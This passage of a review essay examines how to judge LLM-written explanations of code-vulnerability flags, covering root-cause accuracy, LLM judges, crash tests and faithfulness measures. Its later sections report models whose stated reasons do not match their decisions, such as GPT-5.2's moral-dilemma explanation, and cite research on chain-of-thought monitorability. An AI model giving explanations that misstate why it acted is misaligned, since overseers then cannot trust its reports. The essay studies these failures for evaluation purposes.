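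A description can hint at a flaw without using a forbidden word. An experienced reader would take "no visible check" almost as a verdict that the code is vulnerable, and the classifier can learn the same association. The explainer also receives the project and file name, so GPT-5.4 might recognise a published vulnerability and mention the missing check from memory. Pairing vulnerable functions with their patched versions would make a harder test than pairing them with randomly chosen harmless functions, because a useful description would have to change when the patch adds the check.

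### Accurate text and useful text

Two reviewers checked 210 of GPT-5.4's descriptions, seven for each of 30 functions. One judged 205 fully accurate and the other 209. Accuracy is a much easier standard to meet than naming the flaw. For example, the statement that the QEMU function has no branches is accurate but does not help anyone find the out-of-bounds read.

A smaller explainer, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, did far worse in this check, with only 122 and 138 of its 210 descriptions judged fully accurate. Yet the classifier trained on its descriptions reached an F1 of 76.4%, less than a point below the one trained on GPT-5.4's descriptions. Many of the flawed descriptions still mentioned the relevant operations, and the classifier also had access to the code. A good detection score is therefore no evidence that the descriptions are accurate, since a classifier can benefit from text that would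 mislead a developer.

Trad and colleagues also tested VulnLens, without retraining, on 500 functions from another dataset, SecVulEval. Its F1 fell from 77.2% to 65.8%, mainly because it found 64.8% of the vulnerable functions instead of 82.3%. It still scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.0%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (45.8%). They did not test the code-only version on SecVulEval, so it is unclear whether the descriptions improved VulnLens's performance on this dataset.

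GPT-5.4's descriptions cost about $262 per thousand functions, roughly 200 times as much as Lbath and Amini's classifier, which produces no text. This cost weakens one of the main reasons for using a small classifier, unless developers also benefit from reading the descriptions.

### Which description decided the verdict

The descriptions changed the result for one TensorFlow function. The code sets the size of its output from one input and then combines two inputs. According to the descriptions, no visible check ensures that the two are compatible. VulnLens flagged the function, but the version trained on code alone did not, and neither did the full system after Trad and colleagues removed the descriptions.

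This is better evidence of influence than X-LocVul or the clone study provides, because changing the text changed the verdict. But Trad and colleagues removed all seven descriptions at once, so the result does not show that the remark about compatibility was responsible. Replacing one description at a time with a neutral one would help show which of them affected the verdict. The replacements would need to resemble the training texts to avoid the problem that affects the test without text.

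An accurate description of a flaw does not guarantee that the classifier will flag the function. VulnLens missed a vulnerability in `pjmedia_rtcp_xr_rx_rtcp_xr`, which processes network reports, although three general language models identified that the function did not validate the reports' variable lengths. When VulnLens does flag a function, the developer receives seven unranked descriptions, most of which may be unrelated to the flaw or the verdict.

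## Whether the text names the real flaw

A language model can label a vulnerable function correctly and still give the wrong reason. Accuracy does not capture such errors, and BLEU and ROUGE-L can miss them. A proper test needs a reliable account of what is wrong with each function. *Beyond True or False* assembles such accounts for 114 vulnerabilities and compares them with the explanations of ten language models.

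### Establishing the root cause

Most CVE descriptions leave out the cause of the flaw, so the researchers traced 5,078 CVE entries from PrimeVul and two other datasets to the commits that fixed the flaws, and from there to issue reports and developers' discussions. GPT-5 condensed this evidence into a root cause, a short statement of how the triggering condition leads to the unsafe operation. It marked the evidence as conflicting or insufficient in 94 cases. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases by hand, settled 14 and discarded 80.

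They also worked out the root causes of 100 other CVEs without seeing GPT-5's statements, and their conclusions agreed with GPT-5's every time. These 100 CVEs and the 14 settled ones form the test set. Each has a vulnerable and a patched version, which makes 228 code samples.

The complete agreement in *Beyond True or False* is surprising, because people often differ about root causes. In *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) asked two raters to examine 150 vulnerabilities along with their crash reports and fixes. The raters agreed on the CWE category of the root cause in 83% of cases, and on how a marked location related to the defect in 75%. *Beyond True or False* may have used a looser standard for agreement.

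The ten models ranged from Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They received each function with its callers, the functions it calls, and the relevant types and global variables. One prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, and another named a CWE category and asked about that kind of flaw. This produced 4,560 answers, each with a verdict and a root cause.

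GPT-5 was also the LLM judge. An answer matches if the root cause it gives means the same as the reference root cause, even if the wording differs. It fails if it gives a different cause, identifies the wrong variable, function, path or check, omits an essential causal link, or is too generic. For the QEMU function, "no check stops `s->reg` from passing the end of the array" would match, while "no lock protects `s->reg`" and "the input is not validated" would fail. Mistakes in intermediate steps don't count against an answer if the stated cause is right.

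To check GPT-5's judgments, two researchers graded 400 of the answers, half of which GPT-5 had marked as matches. They disagreed with 1.5% of its matches and 9% of its mismatches, so its average accuracy over the two groups was 94.75%. In most of these disagreements, GPT-5 had rejected an explanation that the researchers accepted.

### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

The models gave wrong reasoning for 725 (30.3%) of their 2,394 correct verdicts. The share was 34.6% with the simple prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the category. If GPT-5's error rates were the same here as in the check, the true overall share would be about 29%.

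Half of the samples were vulnerable, and the models gave the right verdict in only 52.5% of their answers, so many correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses. Only 2,280 answers concern vulnerable functions, so at least 114 of the correct verdicts concern patched code. The 30.3% is therefore not the share of detected flaws that the models explained wrongly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the ten models, made such an error on the function `get_conn_text`, which copies an address with `strncpy` and later formats text with `sprintf`. The maximum length passed to `strncpy` can keep the destination from overflowing, but `strncpy` reads past the end of the source if the source is shorter than that length and has no terminating zero byte. According to the reference, this call causes an out-of-bounds read. Claude flagged the function but blamed `sprintf` for writing without a bounds check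 and called the use of `strncpy` "good practice".

The label is correct, but the explanation names the wrong call and the wrong kind of error, a write instead of a read. The complaint about `sprintf` may be reasonable, since that function does not limit how much it writes. But a developer who followed the explanation would repair `sprintf`, leave the real flaw in place, and perhaps trust `strncpy` more than before.

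The researchers defined a reasoning F1 to include such errors in a score. A flag on a vulnerable function counts as correct only if the model's stated root cause matches the real one; otherwise it counts as a missed flaw. Suppose a model examines 100 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. It flags 80 of the vulnerable functions, 50 of them for the right reason, and 60 of the patched versions.

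| | Detection | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 80 | 50 |
| Flaws missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 60 | 60 |
| Precision | 57.1% | 45.5% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 66.7% | 47.6% |

Even the reasoning precision of 45.5% overstates how often a flag comes with a correct explanation. The model raised 140 flags and correctly explained only 50 of them (36%). The reasoning precision is higher because it counts the 30 wrongly explained flags as missed flaws, which removes them from the denominator.

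Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had detection F1 scores of about 60% to 65%, but reasoning F1 scores of only about 29% to 50%. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions and gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Its high recall came mostly from flagging functions readily rather than from identifying their flaws.

The rule for patched functions is more lenient. A flag does not count as a false alarm if the explanation recognises the repair or raises a different concern. This is fair in principle because a patched function may contain another flaw, but the reference cannot show whether the other concern is real.

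### Patched and rewritten versions

The researchers also checked how often each model reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the code. Every model did so in fewer than 30% of pairs. That figure is a share of all pairs, including those where the model missed the flaw, so it doesn't support their conclusion that a model which correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand its repair more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that explained half of the flaws correctly and was right about both versions in 30% of pairs would have understood the repair for 60% of the flaws it explained correctly.

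Newer models still have trouble with pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, on six sets of pairs and graded only the verdicts. Depending on the model and the set, the models got both verdicts right in 6% to 25% of pairs. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, 67.2%, but it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got both right in only 11%. If an explanation has to agree with its verdict, the models could not have explained both versions correctly more often than they got both verdicts right.

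*Beyond True or False* also tested whether explanations stay correct when a program's code changes but its behaviour doesn't. The researchers took 100 small artificial programs and removed comments and names that revealed the flaw. They then made changes such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, but kept the lines that cause the flaw. The average reasoning F1 fell from 53.5% to 26.8% with the simple prompt, and from 62.0% to 47.5% when the prompt named the category.

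The models evidently relied on features of the code unrelated to the flaw. How much is less certain, because the researchers do not say whether the unchanged programs still contained the revealing comments and names. If those programs did, part of the fall comes from losing those hints.

### Twelve kinds of error

The researchers derived twelve types of reasoning error, in four groups, from the 400 answers they graded by hand. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the QEMU function.

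| Group | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Examining code unrelated to the flaw | The answer discusses the return type and ignores the array |
| Understanding the code | Misreading how data moves, which code runs, what happens within a function, or how functions interact | It assumes that `s->reg` returns to zero on each call |
| Logic | Ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, starting from a false assumption, or contradicting itself | It reports a missing check in the patched version and ignores the check that is there |
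| Text generation | Inventing code, proposing a far-fetched attack, or adding boilerplate | It blames a call to `memcpy` that does not exist |

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 mismatched answers into these types. Errors of understanding and logic were the most common for every model, and DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence in 109 answers. Invented code was less common, with 21 cases for Grok 4. Checking that every variable and call in an explanation exists would therefore catch only a minority of the errors. The `sprintf` explanation, for instance, would pass because both calls exist.

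Errors also lead to further errors. For example, a model may misread which branch runs and then base its conclusion on the wrong branch.

### DAGVul's reasoning graphs

DAGVul, the remedy that the researchers propose, trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps linked by arrows that never form a loop. Some steps state facts taken directly from the code. Later steps draw inferences and must cite the earlier steps they depend on, and a final step declares the code vulnerable or safe. For the QEMU function, the graph might read:

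1. Fact: `edid_blob` has a fixed size.
2. Fact: each call reads the array at `s->reg` and then increments `s->reg`.
3. Inference from Step 2: `s->reg` keeps growing over repeated calls.
4. Conclusion from Steps 1 and 3: a later call reads past the end of the array.

In the patched version, another fact, the check on the index, would have to lead to the conclusion that the code is safe.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples with access to the root causes. A filter discarded reasoning that used the reference's own terms or resembled it too closely. After learning from 8,157 such graphs, the model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

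R = w₁ × C + w₂ × M.

C is 1 if every chain of steps that starts from a fact ends in a conclusion, and M is 1 if the conclusion agrees with the reference. The weights are w₁ and w₂. The researchers call these rewards verifiable, but a program can compute only C. DeepSeek-R1 decides M, so its mistakes can lead to a reward for a wrong explanation. C depends only on the form of the graph, so it can be 1 even when a step cites another step correctly but is false.

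The table shows how versions of Qwen3-8B performed with the simple prompt on 114 functions from SVEN, another dataset of vulnerable and patched code. All three scores require the right root cause.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text, no extra training | 57.1% | 77.2% | 65.7% |
| Graph, no extra training | 65.3% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Graph, trained on examples | 72.7% | 56.1% | 63.4% |
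| Graph, also rewarded for the right conclusion | 73.3% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| Graph, also rewarded for complete structure | 80.0% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| DAGVul, with both rewards | 91.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% |

DAGVul's advantage comes entirely from fewer false alarms. Judging from these percentages, it correctly explained 33 of the 57 flaws and raised 3 false alarms. The untrained model writing ordinary text correctly explained 44 flaws and raised 33 false alarms. A team with little time to review flags might prefer DAGVul, but DAGVul is no better than the untrained model at identifying what is wrong with vulnerable code.

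When the prompt named the category, a version based on a Llama model scored 78.9% and the best version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1%. With only 114 functions, that gap could easily be due to chance. Claude Code and Codex, two agents that can look up other code in the project, scored 78.5% and 81.4% in an exploratory test with the simple prompt. Access to the surrounding code may therefore help at least as much as prescribing a format for the reasoning.

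### Why another study found hardly any errors

Lira and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in April 2026. A practitioner rated four inexpensive models' explanations of 251 vulnerable functions. An explanation scored 2 for correctness if it gave the right type of flaw, location and root cause, 1 if it gave the right type but the wrong location or an incomplete cause, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. To get full marks for comprehensiveness, it had to include a method of attack or a suggested repair. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.956 for correctness and 1.928 for comprehensiveness, or 1.942 overall. It received full marks on both for 93.6% of the functions.

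| | *Beyond True or False* | Lira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 114 vulnerabilities and their patched versions | 251 vulnerable functions |
| Models | Ten, from small models to Grok 4 | Four inexpensive models |
| Reference | Root cause drawn from the patch, issues and discussions | CVE data on the type of flaw, affected lines and patch |
| Marks | Match or mismatch | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Grader | GPT-5, checked against people | One practitioner |

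Part of the difference arises because every function in this study was vulnerable, so false alarms could not lower a model's score. But a gap remains even on vulnerable functions alone. On SVEN, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right root cause for 70% of the vulnerable functions when asked directly, and for 77% when asked for a graph. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family, got full marks for correctness on 97% of the functions that Lira and colleagues used. Those functions may have been easier, but the reference probably matters too. If the CVE data give only the type of flaw and the affected lines, a rater has little basis for rejecting an explanation that gets both right but misstates the cause.

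The rater may also have been lenient. GPT-4.1 Mini labelled 24% of the vulnerable functions harmless in the same setting, yet only 9% of its explanations fell short of full marks for correctness. Either the sample contained unusually few of these misses, or the rater gave full marks to some explanations that denied any flaw. With only one rater, the study has no measure of agreement to help decide between the two. Asking several people to grade the same explanations against both kinds of reference would show how much the choice of reference affects the grades.

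*Beyond True or False* is the better guide for a developer who receives flags on unknown code, because its test includes code without the flaw and its references state the cause. However, its percentages apply to older models.

### Newer models and the reliability of judges

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 64 pairs of functions from SVEN, all involving the use of freed memory. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict about 60% of the time but named the right category for only 13% to 16% of the flaws. These flaws often depend on code in other functions, which the models did not receive, so the figures are probably lower than they would be for other categories.

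Two security experts read the explanations. Sonnet 5 relied on outside knowledge, such as a CVE number, in 44% of its answers, and the experts judged 61% of these claims wrong. Some of their judgements are debatable. For example, they rejected a reference to CVE-2019-6974 because they considered the flaw a reference-counting error, not a use of freed memory. But the CVE entry describes a reference-counting error that leads to a use of freed memory.

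Hu and colleagues also had six models fill in a structured form instead of writing free text. The form lists the pointers, each operation that allocates, frees or uses memory, and the order in which these operations occur. Simple programs can check most of the entries against the code and against one another. On every check, the error rates for right and wrong verdicts were within five percentage points of each other. This similarity shows that a right verdict is no evidence of careful reasoning. The errors do not show that a model named the wrong flaw, because some are minor, such as leaving one operation off the list.

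An LLM judge that read ordinary explanations found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where the checks on the form found an error. This figure overstates how often the judge missed an error, because the explanation and the form were separate answers and may have contained different mistakes.

A cleaner test used forms with known errors inserted. When a form listed changes to a piece of memory in the wrong order, for example, GPT-4.1 detected between 0% and 50% of the errors, depending on the category of flaw. Mistral Large detected all of them with almost no false alarms, but on another check it wrongly reported errors in up to 26% of cases. A single judge's verdict on an explanation is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested that judge on the same kind of error.

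Judges do better when they have a reference, as GPT-5 did in *Beyond True or False*. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an LLM judge compared reported flaws with evidence about known vulnerabilities. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 reports, and both of its errors were rejections of correct reports. Comparing two statements of a cause is much easier than finding the cause in the code. But references exist only for flaws that someone has already understood, so this method can measure how well a model explains known flaws but cannot check its explanation of a new one.

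### What a crash can confirm

A test case that triggers the flaw can confirm it without a reference. Ristea and colleagues describe building one as the stage that removes false alarms and leaves a test for checking the repair. For the QEMU function, the test would call `read_next_byte` until the index passes the end of the array, in a build that stops the program at any out-of-bounds access. If the program stops at the line that reads `edid_blob`, the out-of-bounds read is real, however convincing the explanation was. A grader who reads only the explanation and the function may not know whether other code keeps the index in range, but a test that runs the whole program can settle this.

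*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Agents searched twelve parts of Windows for flaws without access to the source code. Each report had to include an explanation of the flaw and a program that triggers a crash. The researchers ran each program on four fresh virtual machines, and GPT-6 Sol compared the explanation with the records of the crash. They accepted 276 of the 334 reports. Of the 58 they rejected, 24 had no verified crash, and a grader with only the explanations might have accepted some of these. Most of the others lacked a file or did not build, and in one the crash happened before the operation described as its cause.

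The crash records also help the judge. When Kim and colleagues paired 30 real crashes with deliberately wrong explanations, GPT-6 Sol rejected all 30. Models' own mistakes may be harder to spot because they are often close to the truth.

A program often crashes in a different place from the mistake that caused the crash. Sijwali and colleagues give an example from pjsip, a library for internet calls. A network message includes the length of each of its parts, and the code checks this length against the number of bytes left. The check omits a four-byte header, so a copy operation three calls deeper reads past the end of the message and crashes. An explanation that identifies the copy as the flaw would match the crash report. A patch that guarded only the copy would stop the crash but leave the faulty check in place. In about half of the 1,954 crashes that Sijwali and colleagues reproduced,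 the developers' fix did not change the file where the program crashed.

A test can also trigger the wrong flaw. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, a model passes if its input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined the 1,286 inputs with which GLM-5.3 passed. Using a procedure that relied partly on a language model, they found that 89 (6.9%) triggered a different flaw. One task concerned how HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, reads a certain kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input instead exploited an unchecked index in another part of the library. It passed because the fixed version also repaired that index.

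Testing the repair that an explanation implies gives further evidence about the cause. Adding a lock will not stop the out-of-bounds read in QEMU, but limiting the index will, so an explanation that blames a missing lock is wrong. Sijwali and colleagues similarly applied each part of a developer's patch on its own, and in 1,275 cases one part was enough to stop the crash. Two raters then examined 53 of the places that such parts changed. One considered 68% of them to be the actual defect, and the other 92%. Testing repairs can thus rule out a wrong explanation, but people may still disagree about whether a repair that works addresses the cause or only prevents the symptom.

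The absence of a crash is weaker evidence. For 62 of the 248 distinct flaws that each model's reports contained, the program that Kim and colleagues ran crashed Windows in only one to three of four attempts. Other flaws, such as missing permission checks, usually cause no crash, and a test can reveal them only if its author has specified who should have access.

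## Whether the text reflects the classifier's decision

Even if a crash confirms that a function reads past the end of an array, the classifier may have flagged the function for another reason. To test whether the explanation reflects the classifier's decision, someone has to change the code, rerun the classifier and see whether its output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have developed several tests of this kind, almost all for models whose input is not source code.

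### Agreement with the label

The easiest check is whether the text gives the same label as the classifier. A text that calls a flagged function safe cannot explain the flag, but agreement is very little evidence that a text reflects the decision, because an explainer that runs only on flagged functions could agree every time by opening each text with "This function is vulnerable". GPT-4's explanations of code-clone verdicts did well on this check, but GPT-4 could infer the verdict from its prompt.

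Explanations may also support false findings. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAFE, a tool that uses a language model to explain warnings from the rule-based analyser Semgrep. Its designers noticed that the explanations implied a vulnerability even when the warning was a false alarm, because the model tended to treat every warning as correct. People also rated how "faithful" SAFE's explanations were, but this meant whether they were free of invented information, not whether they reflected how Semgrep had reached its finding.

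Agreement on the CWE category is a slightly harder test if the classifier predicts a category and the explainer doesn't receive it. Some matches will still occur by chance. About a quarter of the functions in VulExplainer's data belong to CWE-119, so an explainer that always named CWE-119 would match an accurate classifier about a quarter of the time. Two models can also agree on "out-of-bounds read" while relying on different lines. Even a correct label can come with a wrong explanation, as the wrongly explained verdicts in *Beyond True or False* show.

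Grading the text more carefully does not show whether it reflects the classifier's decision. Lira and colleagues found that the models that were worse at detecting flaws also got lower marks for their explanations. They suggest that a model with a coherent internal representation of a flaw explains it better. They may be right, but they compared only four models and did not test what any of them relied on.

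A system can guarantee that its text reflects its verdict by calculating the verdict from the text. *MARS* (2026) does this for malware analysis, a different task from finding flaws in source code. A language model makes claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and fixed rules outside the model convert the claims into a score. Anyone can recalculate the score from the claims, so the claims fully account for the scoring step. The claims may still be false, they don't show why the model made them, and another run may produce different ones.

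### Keeping or removing the cited code

Let p(x) be the classifier's probability that function x is vulnerable, and let C be the code that the text cites. The cited code is sufficient if the classifier gives nearly the same output for C alone, and necessary if the output falls without it:

sufficiency: p(C) ≈ p(x)

necessity: p(x) − p(x without C) is large.

These tests resemble the fidelity measure for highlights, except that someone first has to work out which code the text refers to.

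Suppose a classifier flags a 20-line function with a probability of 0.90. Text A attributes the flag to an unchecked array read and cites two lines. Text B attributes it to the name `i2c` and cites the two lines that contain it. As a control, the tester draws 100 random pairs of lines. The numbers are invented.

| Lines | p with only these lines | p without these lines | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
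| Array read (text A) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Name `i2c` (text B) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Random pairs, average | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

If 45 of the 100 random pairs lower the output by at least 0.20, the lines that text A cites affect the classifier about as much as random ones do. Without this control, the fall of 0.20 might suggest that text A is partly right. If no random pair lowers the output by as much as 0.65, text B has identified lines that matter to the classifier. The random lines should be about as long as the cited ones, since deleting more code usually changes the output more. For the same reason, a text shouldn't get credit for citing half the function.

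Many explanations of vulnerabilities cite something missing, such as a check, so deleting code can't test them. Removing the array read tests whether the classifier relied on the read, which is also present in the patched version. Testing Text A requires adding the check and seeing whether the classifier's output falls. Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions make this easy. LineVul flagged patched functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so texts that attributed its flags to missing checks would probably fail this test in most cases, even when the check was missing.

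### Evidence cited from network messages

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, ran sufficiency and necessity tests on a classifier of network messages in Modbus, a protocol that power grids use to exchange measurements and commands. The classifier, GPT-4o, receives six fields for each message, such as the command code, the length and the time since the previous message, and labels the message normal or critical. It was right about 98% of the time on two datasets. In a separate call, the same model acts as an "auditor" that receives the message and its label and copies out the fields that support the label.

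Keeping only the cited fields preserved the decision in 95.64% of cases. Removing them reversed 73.15% of decisions overall, including 95.27% of critical verdicts but only 44.19% of normal ones. GPT-4o may default to "normal" when nothing looks suspicious, in which case only critical verdicts would need supporting evidence.

These results show that the cited fields usually contain enough information for the decision. They are weaker evidence that the auditor chose the right fields, because Kong and colleagues do not report what happens when random fields are removed. Each message has only six fields, so removing three cited fields removes half of them. The model's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.084 when the auditor had cited one field, 0.148 for two and 0.200 for three, but removing more fields at random might have had a similar effect.

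The auditor did much worse when it had to propose a change that would reverse the label, such as replacing command code 129 with 003. Only 23.43% of its proposals reversed it. The auditor identified relevant fields far more reliably than it predicted how changing one would affect the classifier's decision.

### Predicting the output on altered code

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the classifier will do with similar code. A fair test asks readers to predict the classifier's output on altered code, with and without the explanation. Readers should get the original label in both cases because the explanation usually states it, so predicting that label would not test faithfulness.

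In a simple example, the small classifier computes z = 3u + v − 2, where u stands for the name `i2c` and v for an array read. An observer knows that it flagged the QEMU function and has to predict how it will label the function after each of three edits. Without an explanation, the observer assumes that small edits don't change the label.

| Edit | Actual label | Prediction without a text | Prediction after "No check keeps `s->reg` inside the array" | Prediction after "The flag rests on the name `i2c`" |
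|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `i2c` | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Delete the array read | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Add the bounds check | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Correct predictions | – | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit of a text as the normalised simulatability gain,

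NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. It is 1 if the explanation removes every error, 0 if it doesn't help and negative if it misleads. In the example, the text about `i2c` scores 1 and the text about the missing check scores −2. The second text is correct about the flaw, yet it makes the observer worse at predicting the classifier.

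Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of the questions concerned records, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, some were moral dilemmas, and none involved source code. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the tested models' explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%.

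Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations were harmful, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

An explanation might help predict a model's answers simply by mentioning features that any sensible model would use. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The replacements achieved 28% to 33%, about nine-tenths of the gain from the models' own explanations, although the models that wrote them had no access to the model being predicted.

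Vulnerability explainers that receive only the code and the flag are in the same position as the unrelated models. Their texts might help people predict a classifier's output by pointing to code those people had overlooked, but that would not be evidence that the explainer had information about how the classifier reached its decision. Such evidence would require an explainer with access to the classifier to improve people's predictions more than a similar explainer without access.

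The choice of altered inputs also affects the result. Mayne and colleagues used other real records that differed from the original in at most two features, because artificial edits had produced medically inconsistent patients. Earlier and later versions of a function could serve the same purpose for code. But if a classifier gives nearly all versions the same label, guessing that the label stays the same will usually be correct, which leaves little room for the text to improve accuracy. With 200 altered functions and 95% accuracy without the text, there are only ten errors to correct, and correcting two of them by luck would raise NSG by 20 percentage points.

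### Comparing the text with attributions

Researchers can also compare the text with attribution scores. The alignment measure that Pintore and colleagues use to compare highlights with flawed lines would work here too, with the lines cited in the text replacing the flawed lines. A low value could mean that either the text or the attribution is wrong. A high value is weak evidence that the text reflects the classifier's decision if the explainer received the scores, since it may have copied them. The test is most useful when the explainer hasn't seen the scores and the attribution method has already passed a test with a known answer.

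### What circuits inside a model can add

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) looked inside the model instead of scoring its input. They examined Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters, as it classified 236 vulnerable and 236 harmless C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. The five attention heads that differed most between the two groups concentrated their attention more sharply in harmless functions. They call these heads "safety detectors" and conclude that the model detects signs of safe code, such as bounds checks, and flags a function when it detects none.

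If this is right, a sentence about a missing check could be a fairly faithful account of why the classifier flagged a function. However, Al Atiiq and colleagues did not compare any generated text with the heads, and their experiments fit the conclusion poorly. They switched off parts of the model and reran it on functions it had classified correctly.

| Part switched off | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Harmless functions still classified correctly |
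|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| All of layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| All of layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

The head in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors. Disabling it made the model miss almost four in ten of the vulnerable functions, while the model still classified nearly all the harmless ones correctly. If the head detected safety, disabling it should have made the model flag more functions. Disabling all of layer 7 or layer 11 made the model misclassify more than a third of the harmless functions, which fits the theory better. But disabling a whole layer can disrupt much besides safety detection, and the model still classified about 95% of the harmless functions correctly without layer 6 and about 97% without layer 10.

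The percentages in the table match a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 harmless functions. If those were all the functions that the model had classified correctly, it had found only about a third of the vulnerable ones. Its default answer then looks like "harmless" rather than "vulnerable". Function length may also be a simpler explanation for the attention patterns, since attention tends to spread out in longer functions and the two groups may have differed in length.

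Al Atiiq and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool such a model by adding irrelevant checks to vulnerable code. Trying this would be a good test of their theory. If irrelevant checks stopped the model from flagging the code, an explanation that blamed a particular missing check would be too specific, because the model would be responding to checks in general.

They also don't report switching off random heads or neurons. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) include this control in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, which is probably the closest existing test of vulnerability explanations. They had DeepSeek-14B, a language model that writes out its reasoning, analyse 200 pieces of code. They then fed the reasoning back into the model and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input.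 The probes detected whether the reasoning included a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.98.

The model had just read the reasoning, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well as the probes, so the probe results don't show that the reasoning reflects what happens inside the model. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues found the direction in the model's internal activity that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability, and replaced the activity along it with an average value. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases.

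Changing the activity along each of five random directions altered between 5 and 11 verdicts, so much of the effect could come simply from disturbing the model. The difference between the intervention and the random directions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The intervention also removed the identification of a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 texts that had contained it, again more often than random directions did (p = 0.034). This is some evidence that the internal signal linked to this step influences the verdict. The probe only registered whether the text identified a vulnerability, not which one, so the experiment can't show that the reason stated in the text was the reason for the verdict.

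### When an edit gives the wrong answer

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removing or masking words is an unreliable way to test language models' explanations, partly because the resulting text may look unnatural. Similarly, code with two lines missing may not compile, and a classifier trained on complete functions may react to the damage. Random deletions provide only a partial control, because deleting a declaration does more damage than deleting a log message. Renaming a variable or adding a working check is usually a better test because it leaves the code valid.

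*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) defends using strange inputs because people also need to understand a model's decisions about confusing examples. This is reasonable when the model explains its decision about the altered input, as in that study, but it doesn't justify using a damaged version of a function to check a text that describes the decision about the original.

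Outputs can also vary between runs, so a label may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. This mainly affects language models, since a conventional classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output each time. Li and colleagues ran their model twice without any intervention and got identical texts, which rules out variation between runs as the cause of their results. Mayne and colleagues calculated the NSG for an observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question. It would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% for the model's actual explanations, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Variation between runs therefore accounts for only part of the explanations' failures.

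Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a trivial change, such as a missing comma, can alter even a consistent model's answer. A tester can measure this sensitivity in code by adding blank lines or changing the spacing. If such edits often change the label, a single label change after a more meaningful edit is weak evidence that the edit's meaning caused it.

A classifier's verdict can also stay the same after the lines cited in the explanation are removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite language models that still reported a sentiment after every word expressing it had been removed. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a published vulnerability and flag the function without the lines at fault. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count against the explanation, because the text may be wrong about which lines mattered. However, the model may have relied on those lines as well as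 other evidence that was enough on its own.

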